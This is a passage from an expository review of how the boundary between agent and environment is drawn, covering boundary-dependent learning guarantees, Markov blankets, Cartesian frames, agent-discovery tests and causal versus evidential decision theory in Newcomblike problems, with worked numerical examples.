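Software agents built on large language models have a similar division. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers first optimise such a model to predict text, then adapt it for control by connecting it to tools and to software that orchestrates their use. The paper calls the result "Cartesian agency". It says the split makes tools and oversight modular, but warns of a bottleneck where control passes between the model and the surrounding software. If that software garbled one tool request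 in ten, it would be like the faulty controller. The product as a whole could then fall short even if the model made the best available requests.

### One learner, two guarantees

The delivery robot's designers knew the transition model, but Jiang studies learners that have to estimate values from data without one. In his opening example, a program learns to play a video game from images of the screen, and a preliminary step shrinks each image to save computation. We can treat this step as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program receives the same numbers either way, but Q* will generally differ, because the full-size image can show details that the small one loses.

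Jiang shows the consequence in a problem with a single decision. A learner meets context A or context B with equal probability. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. From a set of candidate functions that predict the reward, the learner chooses the one with the smallest average squared error on its data, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Here the set contains only one function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

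Since this function treats A and B alike, we could also say that the environment merges them before the learner sees anything. The learner then has one context, in which the action earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learning algorithm can't distinguish the two descriptions, because it does the same calculations in both.

The standard theory promises that the learner's average reward will be at least

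v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

v* is the best possible average reward, which is 0.5 under both descriptions. C reflects how well the data cover the actions and is 1 when there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, which is 0 in the example. The last term, ε′, is the average squared gap between the true reward function and the nearest candidate.

| | Learner merges A and B | Environment merges A and B |
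|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Candidate's prediction | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| Squared gap, ε′ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

Rewards never fall below 0, so a guarantee of −0.5 is uninformative. If the merging is described as part of the environment, the guarantee is exact. The learner averages 0.5 under either description because it has no choice of action. Jiang offers the example only to show that the theory is inconsistent, and he adds that a sharper formula wouldn't remove the discrepancy as long as it penalises the gap at all.

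The usual theory assumes realisability, here meaning that the true reward function is among the candidates. This holds in one column of the table and fails in the other. Jiang also proves that a learner can't always tell from ordinary data whether it holds. Suppose there are so many contexts that the learner never meets the same one twice, and half of its rewards are 1 and half are 0. If each reward comes from a coin toss, a constant prediction of 0.5 is correct. If each context has its own fixed reward, 0.5 is wrong everywhere. A learner that could return to the same context would soon find out which is true, but in most applications only a simulator allows that.

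The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting situations doesn't depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment, because we can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. The machine with the faulty controller likewise had a value of 12.44 under both descriptions. The optimal policy and its value do depend on the line, as does the Bellman error, which is the amount by which a guessed value function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation.

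### Random numbers on the far side

Jiang calls the most extreme case "boundary 0". Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan showed in 2000 that a modeller can make every transition deterministic by drawing all the random numbers at the start and storing them in the state. For a computer game, this is roughly the same as including the random-number generator's state in the game's state.

For the delivery robot with a sound controller, this would fix a list of every future battery outcome before the robot set out. An agent that could read the list would work in Low whenever the list showed that the battery would survive, and charge otherwise. Its value from High would be 15.5 on average, compared with 13.79 for a robot that can't see the future. No real robot could get 15.5, so an algorithm that tried to learn those values would be trying to learn values its own policy could never achieve.

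Learning from demonstrations can fail when the learner and demonstrator have different boundaries. Suppose a player's early moves set the probability, always at least one half, that a game ends in position A rather than B. The player then has to name the position. A learner that can't tell A from B should always answer "A", so it should make early moves that raise the probability of A. A demonstrator that can tell them apart will always answer correctly, so its early moves don't affect its success. Jiang uses an example with this structure to show that perfect demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner with a different boundary. Training a network to imitate a planner that works by copying and restoring the game's memory carries the same kind of risk, because the planner can exploit random numbers that the network never sees.

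### A guarantee that ignores the line

Jiang's repair is to refer to states and actions only through the numbers that the candidate functions assign to them, averaged over data that could arise naturally. He calls a candidate f* valid if it meets two conditions:

1. For every policy that the learner might end up with, the average prediction of f* equals the average reward.
2. The squared error of any other candidate exceeds that of f* by exactly the average squared difference between the two functions.

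If there is a valid candidate, the learner's average reward is at least that of the policy based on f*, minus 2√(Cε), and the bound no longer includes ε′. In the example, the constant prediction of 0.5 is correct on average, so it is valid and the guarantee is 0.5 whether or not we separate A from B.

The repair fails without the second condition. Suppose both contexts yield exactly 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is right on average, and another predicts 0.6 in both. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so the learner chooses the second candidate, even though it is wrong on average.

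Jiang extends the approach to multi-step tasks using fitted Q-iteration, which imitates value iteration by fitting a candidate function to each round of updates. The theory can't start from Q*, because Q* depends on the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang instead assumes that for every candidate there is another that matches its Bellman update on average. He then shows that some candidate matches its own update on average, and this candidate takes the place of Q*.

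Jiang proves that, when a valid candidate exists, the new guarantee is at least as good as the old one provided ε is no more than half of ε′. He leaves open how the two compare when no candidate is valid. The conditions refer to every candidate and every policy the learner might reach, so checking them all would take an impractical amount of computation, though ordinary data are enough to test any one of them. He doesn't propose abandoning boundary-dependent theories, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with.

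The learner is also now measured against the policy of a valid candidate rather than the best policy in the world. This is the right comparison for checking whether a program has learnt as much as its design allows. It is less useful for checking whether the design is at fault, for instance because shrinking the image has removed the ball.

### When the line moves

A modeller usually sets the boundary between agent and environment once and keeps it fixed. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as the agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. For example, an infant has to watch how its hand moves before it can choose where to put it.

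Suppose, for example, that the robot with the faulty controller learns to watch the charger's light and immediately repeat a failed "charge" command within the same step. If the faults are independent, only one request in a hundred now fails. The value of High rises from 12.44 to 13.64, and the difference between the two ways of drawing the boundary shrinks from 1.35 to 0.15. A modeller could then treat charging itself as the robot's action and lose very little accuracy. Knowing the exact failure rate without being able to repeat a command would leave the value at 12.44.

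An environment that contains other learners can change even if the agent's own abilities don't. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers two agents that act in the same world, where the next state depends on both of their actions. From the point of view of agent 1, agent 2 is part of the environment. The transition model that agent 1 faces in episode e is therefore an average over what agent 2 might do:

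Pₑ(s'|s,a₁) = Σ P(s'|s,a₁,a₂) πₑ(a₂|s)

The sum runs over agent 2's actions, and πₑ is agent 2's policy in that episode. When agent 2 learns and changes its policy, Pₑ can change too, even though the physics, P(s'|s,a₁,a₂), stays the same.

Suppose two delivery robots share a charger. If our robot tries to charge in Low and finds the charger busy, it waits for a step, earning nothing and using no power. If the other robot occupies the charger half the time, High is worth 11 and Low is worth 9, and our robot should try to charge in Low. If the other robot occupies it 90% of the time, trying to charge is worth only 2.81, while working until the battery is flat is worth 3.64, so our robot should work. The better choice changes when the charger is busy about 86% of the time.

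Malenfant measures such changes with a "variation budget". With each new episode, the budget grows by the largest change in the transition probabilities for any state and action, plus the largest change in any expected reward. In the charger example, the probability of getting from Low to High by trying to charge falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the probability of staying in Low rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the episode adds 0.8 to the budget. A budget of zero means the agent faces the same process throughout.

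Malenfant is mainly interested in what an agent can reuse from one episode to the next. He defines an invariant core as the longest sequences of steps that all successful attempts have in common. In a game where a player has to get through a locked door, every success includes finding the key, reaching the door and opening it, so the player can safely learn those steps as a routine. But if a partner learns to fetch the key, the player can succeed without finding one, and that step is no longer part of the core. Malenfant proves that each episode has a core if it ends at a single goal, but the core may change from one episode to the next. In the worst case, two successive cores share only the step of reaching the goal.

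By the control rule, the boundary in Malenfant's examples stays where it was, although he describes these changes as instability in the boundary. Our robot never controlled the other one, and only the transition model of its environment drifts. Whether the model drifts depends on where the boundary is drawn. A company that programs both robots can draw it around the pair and choose their actions jointly, using a transition model that never changes. But the number of joint actions to compare grows quickly. With two actions each, two robots have four joint actions and ten robots have 1,024.

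A robot that controls only itself can treat the other robot's policy as a hidden part of the state and infer it from how often the charger is busy, much as it could infer the age of its battery. If the other robot is adapting to what the first robot does, the hidden state has to include how the other robot learns as well as its current policy.

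## Finding the boundary in a system's own dynamics

An MDP is defined with the boundary between agent and environment already fixed, and the control rule can be applied only after someone has specified the agent. Several researchers have instead started by describing a whole system without labelling any part as the agent, then looked for a boundary in how its parts depend on one another.

### Markov blankets

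In the loop of actions and percepts, agent and environment affect each other only through those two channels. A Markov blanket is a statistical version of this idea. A set of variables B is a blanket between an inside I and an outside E if

P(I,E|B) = P(I|B) P(E|B)

Once we know the state of the blanket, B, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets in 1988 to simplify calculations in Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. If we read the arrows as running from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

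Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. Movement in the house, whether of a burglar or a cat, can set it off, and so can a power surge. A neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. If we know the state of both, learning that there was a burglar doesn't change the probability that he calls. Power surges have nothing to do with burglars or cats, but they are in the blanket of "movement" because, once we know the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

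The neuroscientist Karl Friston used blankets differently. His free energy principle holds that living systems persist by keeping their free energy low, where free energy is an upper bound on how surprising their sensory inputs are under a model of the world. In a simulation published in 2013, he let particles move through a fluid under short-range forces until they formed a clump. He then recorded which particles affected which, chose the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and used the record to identify their blanket. He labelled a blanket particle "sensory" if external particles affected it and "active" otherwise. The blanket surrounded the internal particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell, which Bruineberg and colleagues find unsurprising because the forces were short-range and the particles densely packed.

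Later writers have treated such blankets as the real boundaries of cells, minds and societies. Bruineberg and colleagues quote one paper according to which any system with a blanket can be regarded as a rudimentary agent.

### Too many blankets

This would make agents very common. Every variable in the alarm network has a blanket, including John's phone call. A rock has one too if heat and pressure reach its interior only through its surface, because the surface then separates the interior from the air in the required sense.

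Bruineberg and colleagues point out that counting only systems that minimise free energy, as Friston's defenders might propose, excludes few candidates. Researchers have modelled the Earth's climate system as having a Markov blanket, and have analysed a Watt governor, the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine, as a minimiser of free energy. Few people would accept the implication that the governor is a cognitive system.

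Blankets can also include the wrong things. In the knee-jerk reflex, spinal neurons make the leg kick in response to either a command from the patient's brain or a signal set off by a doctor's hammer. If we treat the brain's command as the internal state, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, and Friston's labels would make it a sensory state. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then join the blanket as another cause of the leg's movement.

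One could object that this network is too coarse. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add these steps, the signal from the muscle replaces the hammer in the blanket. The blanket therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes, and there is usually a closer cause to add between any cause and the neuron. Friston's simulation involved similar choices, such as treating eight particles as internal and counting only electrochemical influences, although the particles also pushed one another.

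Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the literature uses "Markov blanket" to mean both a feature of a model (a "Pearl blanket"), like a contour line on a map, and a supposed feature of the world (a "Friston blanket"), like a mountain. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that there are any Friston blankets. To show that, somebody would have to argue that one network is the right model of the organism, and it isn't clear what the blanket would add to that argument.

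The replies disagree about how far this criticism should go. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but object to making it sharp, because they see a continuum between treating a blanket as a useful device and treating it as real. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a realist view. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is harsher than the original paper and argues that Friston blankets wouldn't serve their proponents' purposes even if we accepted them. According to *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), anything that has to work out the consequences of its own actions must represent its own boundary, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

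Even on a continuum, some blankets could survive many reasonable choices of variables. A cell membrane probably would, whereas the doctor's hammer dropped out as soon as we added the tendon. Somebody would have to show this case by case, and surviving those choices still wouldn't distinguish a cell from a rock.

### Leaks in a boundary

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* distinguishes the two directions of influence across the blanket. It divides the state of the whole world into four parts: the viscera V inside the system, an active boundary A that the viscera mainly control, a passive boundary P that the environment mainly controls, and the environment E. In a thermostat, these could be the circuit, the switch, the thermometer and the room. Pearl's definition doesn't cover circular diagrams, but the loop between agent and environment doesn't produce one here because influence runs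 only from one time step to the next.

Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures by how much. "Infiltration" is the information that the present environment gives about the system's next viscera and active boundary, beyond what the system's own present state already gives:

I(Vₜ₊₁,Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ,Aₜ,Pₜ)

He combines this quantity over time, for example by averaging. "Exfiltration" is the corresponding leak from the viscera to the outside that bypasses the active boundary.

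Suppose the thermometer reads "cold", and a sound thermostat would always switch the heater on. The room is damp half the time, which the thermometer doesn't register, and when it is damp, a short circuit turns the switch off one time in ten. The infiltration at this step is about 0.05 bits, compared with the full bit needed to reveal whether the room was damp. Sealing the circuit would reduce the infiltration to zero.

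Critch's definition of a living system requires a tight boundary and a decision rule that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule must predict the system well over time, so the system's behaviour can't destroy the boundary that makes the rule accurate. The rule doesn't have to maximise anything, because Critch thinks many organisms are better described as settling for what is good enough.

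This does not by itself exclude rocks. An undisturbed rock keeps its boundary, and a rule under which very little changes predicts the rock's behaviour well. To exclude it, we would have to restrict which rules count as making decisions, and Critch leaves the choice of rules open.

### Cartesian frames

Another approach is to write the boundary in a form that we can compare with other boundaries. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of possible worlds as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. We can write the frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

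Suppose our delivery robot and a rival company's robot each go to North Street or South Street. There are four possible worlds, NN, NS, SN and SS, where the first letter is our robot's street.

| | Rival goes north | Rival goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Go north | NN | NS |
| Go south | SN | SS |

An agent can ensure a result if the result holds in every column of one of its rows. Our robot can ensure that it is in North Street by choosing the top row. It can't ensure that the robots are in different streets, because each row contains one world where they are and one where they aren't.

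The same four worlds also fit a different frame:

| | Rival goes north | Rival goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | NN | SS |
| Avoid | SN | NS |

This robot can ensure that the two are in different streets, but not that it is in North Street. A list of the possible worlds therefore doesn't determine the agent's options. A robot that sees where its rival goes before choosing has all four rows and can ensure either result. Garrabrant and colleagues would call a robot with only two of these rows a subagent of the one with four. They also treat a department as a subagent of its company, and an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent of its earlier self, which had more options.

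If we swap the rows and columns, the rival becomes the agent and our robot becomes part of its environment. The definition allows this for any frame, even one whose columns are kinds of weather. We can also treat the two robots as one agent. The frame then has four rows and a single column, and the combined agent can ensure any of the four worlds.

The boundary can also shift when we describe the world in less detail. Suppose we record only whether the robots are in the same street. In the "go north or go south" frame, our robot still can't ensure either result. In the "follow or avoid" frame, following gives "same" and avoiding gives "different" whatever the rival does, so the two columns are now identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical columns as one, because choosing between them doesn't change the outcome. The environment therefore has only one option, and our robot alone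 determines the result.

The cells can hold utilities instead of worlds. In an example from the paper, a driver values the highway at 5 in any weather, and the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine. She can ensure 5 by taking the highway, but to compare the roads' expected utilities we also need probabilities for the weather. The seaside road is better exactly when sunshine is more than twice as likely as rain.

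Frames are useful for checking what follows from a proposed boundary, but they don't detect agents. Somebody has to supply the rows, and the theory assumes that the agent can freely choose any of them.

### The intervention test

Blankets describe how a system's parts currently depend on one another. *Discovering Agents* instead tests whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat passes the test only when considered together with its designer.

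The test uses ordinary variables, which describe what happens on one occasion, and mechanism variables, which describe how each ordinary variable depends on its causes on every occasion. For a thermostat in a cold room, the ordinary variables could be the switch setting, the temperature and the occupants' comfort. Their mechanisms are the rule built into the thermostat, the heater's effect on the room, and the occupants' taste in temperatures. An experimenter changes either the heater's effect or the occupants' taste, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the thermostat's rule changes.

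| What the experimenter changes | Thermostat alone | Thermostat with an informed designer |
|---|---|---|
| The heater now cools the room | Same rule | New rule |
| The occupants now prefer the cold | Same rule | New rule |
| The heater now cools the room, but comfort no longer depends on temperature | Same rule | Same rule |
| The occupants now prefer the cold, but the switch no longer affects the heater | Same rule | Same rule |

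The thermostat on the wall never adapts, but its designer changes the rule when the heater or the occupants' taste changes, so the rule depends on both. The last two rows show what the designer is trying to achieve. If temperature makes no difference to comfort, the designer has no reason to care what the heater does, so temperature matters only as a means. Comfort affects nothing else in this model, and the designer still responds to a change in taste, so the procedure labels comfort as a utility. If the switch has no effect, no rule is better than any other and the designer leaves the rule alone. The designer's earlier changes were therefore made because of the switch's effects, so the procedure labels the switch as a decision.

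The agent has to be able to find out about the changes. If the heater misbehaves on a single evening, the designer has no chance to respond, so the lack of a response is not evidence either way. In the paper's main example, a mouse can go left or right across ice to find cheese. It slips in the wrong direction one time in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Heading right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten instead, that probability falls to 0.3, and after enough trials the mouse should head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip three times in four.

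By the same test, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent. The trained policy generally isn't, because it is usually fixed and doesn't adapt to new effects of its actions.

*Discovering Agents* proves that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies the agents, their decisions and their utilities. One assumption is that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation the experimenter creates, so the guarantee doesn't cover a designer who notices the altered heater but makes a mistake in the new wiring. Another is that no two agents have the same utility. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as one agent.

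The answer also depends on the chosen variables, as the paper acknowledges. The procedure labels temperature as the utility if we leave comfort out of the model, and as the decision if we leave out the switch instead. The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic" that estimates their rewards. An accurate model of this design can contain two agents with different utilities if it is detailed, or a single agent that pursues reward if it is coarser.

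*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to the mechanism variables because the mouse example contains an agent only when they are included, although the causal models with and without them are essentially the same. It also argues that a graded answer would be more appropriate than the procedure's yes-or-no one, and proposes a continuous measure that works in ordinary causal models.

One defence of the mechanism variables is that they add information. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with a designer behave identically until somebody tampers with the heater, so a model that describes only their ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them. This information may be easy to obtain in a computer simulation, where an experimenter can alter any mechanism and run the system again, but it is much harder to obtain for a firm or a wild animal.

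### Agents that move or change their material

Blankets and intervention tests both assign a fixed set of variables to the agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that fixed sets are too restrictive. A glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule, shows the difficulty. The glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If we draw a boundary around the three-by-three block that contains it at the start, then after twelve steps the glider has left the block and the boundary encloses only empty cells.

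Drawing a new boundary at every step and matching each outline with the next works for a glider on its own. But if two gliders collide and one emerges, we can't tell from the separate snapshots whether it is either of the originals. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's 2013 blanket. To add a variable for the glider's position, we would already need to know which cells make up the glider at each moment. Some histories of the grid also contain no glider, although all the cells are still there.

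A fixed set of variables may work well enough for a delivery robot, whose parts travel together, but it is less suitable for an organism that replaces its molecules or a company that replaces its staff.

Biehl instead looks for patterns in both space and time, which consist of particular values of particular variables at particular moments. He requires every part of a pattern to make the other parts more probable. To check this, we divide the pattern into parts and calculate

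log₂ [ P(whole pattern) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …) ]

The pattern's "complete local integration" is the smallest value over all the ways of dividing it. If this is positive, the pattern counts as an entity.

Suppose a system has two cells. Each starts on or off with equal probability, independently of the other, and then never changes. The pattern "left cell on now and on at the next step" has a probability of 1/2. Its two parts also have a probability of 1/2 each, and the product of those probabilities is 1/4. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, which gives an integration of 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity. The pattern "left cell on now and right cell on now" has a probability of 1/4, the same as the product of its parts' probabilities. Its integration is 0, so it is not an entity.

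Not every entity is an agent. Biehl notes that a soap bubble also holds together in this way. He defines perception and action for entities, but not the pursuit of goals, which he considers a defining feature of agents. The calculation is infeasible for large systems without approximations, because even a pattern of twenty cells can be divided in about 52 trillion ways. Biehl's worked examples use systems with two variables.

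### What each approach needs in advance

All of these approaches leave some choices to the modeller, though not the same ones.

| Approach | What the modeller supplies | What the approach then gives |
|---|---|---|
| Friston's blankets | Variables, the influences that count, the internal states | The blanket and its sensory and active parts |
| Critch's boundaries | A division of the world into four parts | How much information leaks across the boundary |
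| Cartesian frames | Each side's options and the resulting worlds | What the agent can ensure, and how frames are related |
| *Discovering Agents* | Variables and a way to alter each mechanism | Which variables are decisions and which are utilities |
| Biehl's patterns | Elementary variables and their transition probabilities | Which patterns hold together as entities |

Biehl's approach requires the fewest assumptions about what an agent is made of, but it doesn't show whether an entity acts for a purpose. The intervention test can show this, at least for ideal agents, but it requires suitable variables to begin with and far more access to the system.

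The choice of which variables count as actions can also create the appearance of an agent. Tsiokos (2026) demonstrates this in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, using a toy world where a system moves around a ring. He measures "empowerment", the most information that a system's choice of actions can carry to the later state of the world outside it. A system with only one available action has zero empowerment. A system driven by an outside schedule also has zero empowerment if the modeller treats the schedule as part of the environment. If the modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's own choices, the measured empowerment is one bit.

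The same mistake is possible with a heater on a timer. The heater's settings affect the room's temperature just as they would if something were choosing them, so we can't work out from a record of settings and temperatures whether the timer's schedule belongs in the list of actions or in the transition model. To decide that, we have to find out what sets the timer. Tsiokos accepts that his results depend on the modeller's choice of variables and time horizon, and regards these choices as part of specifying the level at which an agent exists.

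## Treating one's own action as a free choice

An agent takes only one action at a time, but the expected-utility formula compares every available action, so it requires P(s'|s,a) even for actions the agent will never take. For example, if the delivery robot always charges in Low, the formula still uses the probability that it would go flat by working in Low. On a causal reading, P(s'|s,a) is the probability that s' would follow if somebody imposed action a from outside. On an evidential reading, it is the probability of s' given the news that the agent takes action a.

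### Imposed and observed actions

Suppose a company wants to use its records to estimate the risk that a robot goes flat when it works in Low. As before, half the batteries are new, with a 2% risk, and half are old, with a 50% risk. Until now, a dispatcher who knows each battery's age has let robots with new batteries work in Low 95% of the time and robots with old batteries 5% of the time. Of the robots that worked in Low, 95% therefore had new batteries, and only 4.4% went flat. If the company ordered robots to work in Low at random, 26% would go flat. The break-even risk is about 6.8%, so a company that relied on the 4.4% in its records would wrongly choose to give that order.

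Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give a formula for each reading. Let h be a fact that already holds when the agent acts but that the agent can't observe, such as the age of the battery. Leaving out the observed state, we have

Causal: P(s'|do(a)) = Σ P(s'|h,a) P(h)

Evidential: P(s'|a) = Σ P(s'|h,a) P(h|a)

Both sums run over the possible values of h. Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means that somebody sets the action to a regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Both formulas use the same term, P(s'|h,a), for the effect of working on each kind of battery, and differ only in whether the action changes the probability of having that kind.

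The two readings agree whenever P(h|a) = P(h), meaning that the action is not evidence about the hidden fact. This holds if there is no hidden fact. It also holds if the battery's age has no influence on the robot's choice. A robot that decides to work is then no more likely to have a new battery, so the risk is 26% on both readings. An evidential reasoner who knows how the robot chooses would therefore ignore the 4.4% in the records. The readings differ only if the agent's action is evidence of something the agent neither observes nor causes.

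### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version with a predictor that has been right in 99% of previous cases. A person sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

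| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On the evidential reading, taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 99% likely that the box is empty. The expected values are

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

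On the causal reading, the choice can't affect what is already in the box. Let q be the probability that it contains $1,000,000. Taking only that box then has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

With these prizes, taking one box has the higher evidential value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are therefore fairly common, since employers predict whether their staff will be trustworthy and parents predict what their children will do. A predictor that could read an artificial agent's source code might be much more accurate.

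Defenders of the evidential answer point out that people who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires, while people who take both hardly ever do. Defenders of the causal answer reply that the predictor decided which kind of person to reward before the choice began, so someone who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 would have left with nothing by taking only one. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one.

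Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that makes the evidential reading look worse. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their score by 10 points, and petting the kitten is worth 1 point. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and uninfected agents 20% of the time. On the evidential reading, petting is worth 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and refusing is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2, so the agent refuses. But refusing doesn't cure an infection, so on the causal reading petting is better by 1 point.

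An evidentialist can reply that an agent usually feels its own fondness for the kitten. Once the agent has taken this feeling into account, its choice may give it no further evidence about the parasite, and the two readings agree again. This reply depends on the parasite influencing the choice only through feelings that the agent can notice.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision rules by how much utility agents get from using them, and conclude that neither reading is the final answer. Agents that adopted a rule of taking one box would mostly be rich, but those that adopted a rule of refusing kittens would have the parasite as often as before. A causal theorist can object that, in Newcomb's problem, this standard compares people who faced boxes with different contents.

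### What goes into the state

A modeller's choice of state can determine the answer to Newcomb's problem. If the state records whether the opaque box is full, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each state. This is still true if the agent can't observe the state, because an agent in a POMDP updates its belief only after acting, so its belief about the contents is the same whichever action it considers. The usual advice to include in the state everything about the past that matters for the future therefore leads to the causal answer, taking both boxes.

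The modeller could instead use a single state, "facing the boxes", from which taking one box leads to the million with probability 0.99 and taking both does so with probability 0.01. The same formula then favours taking one box. Everitt and colleagues show that the modeller can always remove the hidden state without changing the evidential value of any action. The causal value can change, because the causal and evidential values are identical when nothing is hidden. They call it an open question which uncertainties belong in the hidden state and which belong in the transition probabilities.

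One could object that the single-state model isn't causal, since 0.99 is not the probability of getting the million if somebody imposed the choice. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to measure the causal probability. An experimenter would assign actions at random to many similar agents, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. The opaque box would then be full equally often in both groups, and those who took both boxes would average $1,000 more. To measure the evidential probability, the experimenter would watch similar agents make their own choices. Both experiments are sound, so their results don't determine which probability an agent should use.

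The readings also lead to different behaviour before the agent reaches the boxes. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent will sign if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. The contract makes taking one box better by $1,000, so the predictor will probably predict that choice, and the agent can expect $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000 instead of $11,000. An evidential agent would take one box anyway and doesn't need the contract. But it will refuse a free look inside the opaque box before choosing, because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw.

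An evidential agent that acts repeatedly also has to decide how much of its own behaviour to treat as evidence. Suppose the agent with the possible parasite can pay a doctor to test for and remove it, and might meet a kitten later. If the agent treats only its next action as evidence, it may pay for the test. If it treats its whole policy as evidence, its plan to refuse any kitten suggests that it is healthy, so it may skip the doctor. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent doesn't face this choice, because intervening on its future actions gives it no evidence about the present.

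### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

A learner could avoid the dispute by trying both actions and recording the rewards. Whether this works depends on what the predictor predicts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. Its example is a self-driving car that could drive carefully or aggressively. If the car picks a style at random each day, other drivers don't know which to expect, and the results may favour careful driving. But if careful cars become common, drivers who learn that these cars rarely take risks may start cutting in front of them.

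Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards can also depend directly on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

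p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The optimal policy is to always take one box, which is worth 10 points. But under any given policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 points more than taking one.

A policy is ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only actions that have the highest expected return given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues call this strong ratifiability. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, and its expected return is only 5.

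Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. A learner that still occasionally tries taking both boxes can't settle on the optimal policy of taking one, because it would find that taking both pays more and change its policy.

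The same learner would take one box if the predictor foresaw each individual action with fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomised. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary MDP. They think predicting the policy is more realistic for artificial agents, because a program's individual choices can be hard to foresee even though anyone with its source code can work out their probabilities.

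A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with the Death in Damascus problem. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts the man's policy and goes where he expects to find him. Surviving is worth 10 points. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability p, and Death independently goes there with the same probability, the man's policy is worth 20p(1 − p). The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5 points.

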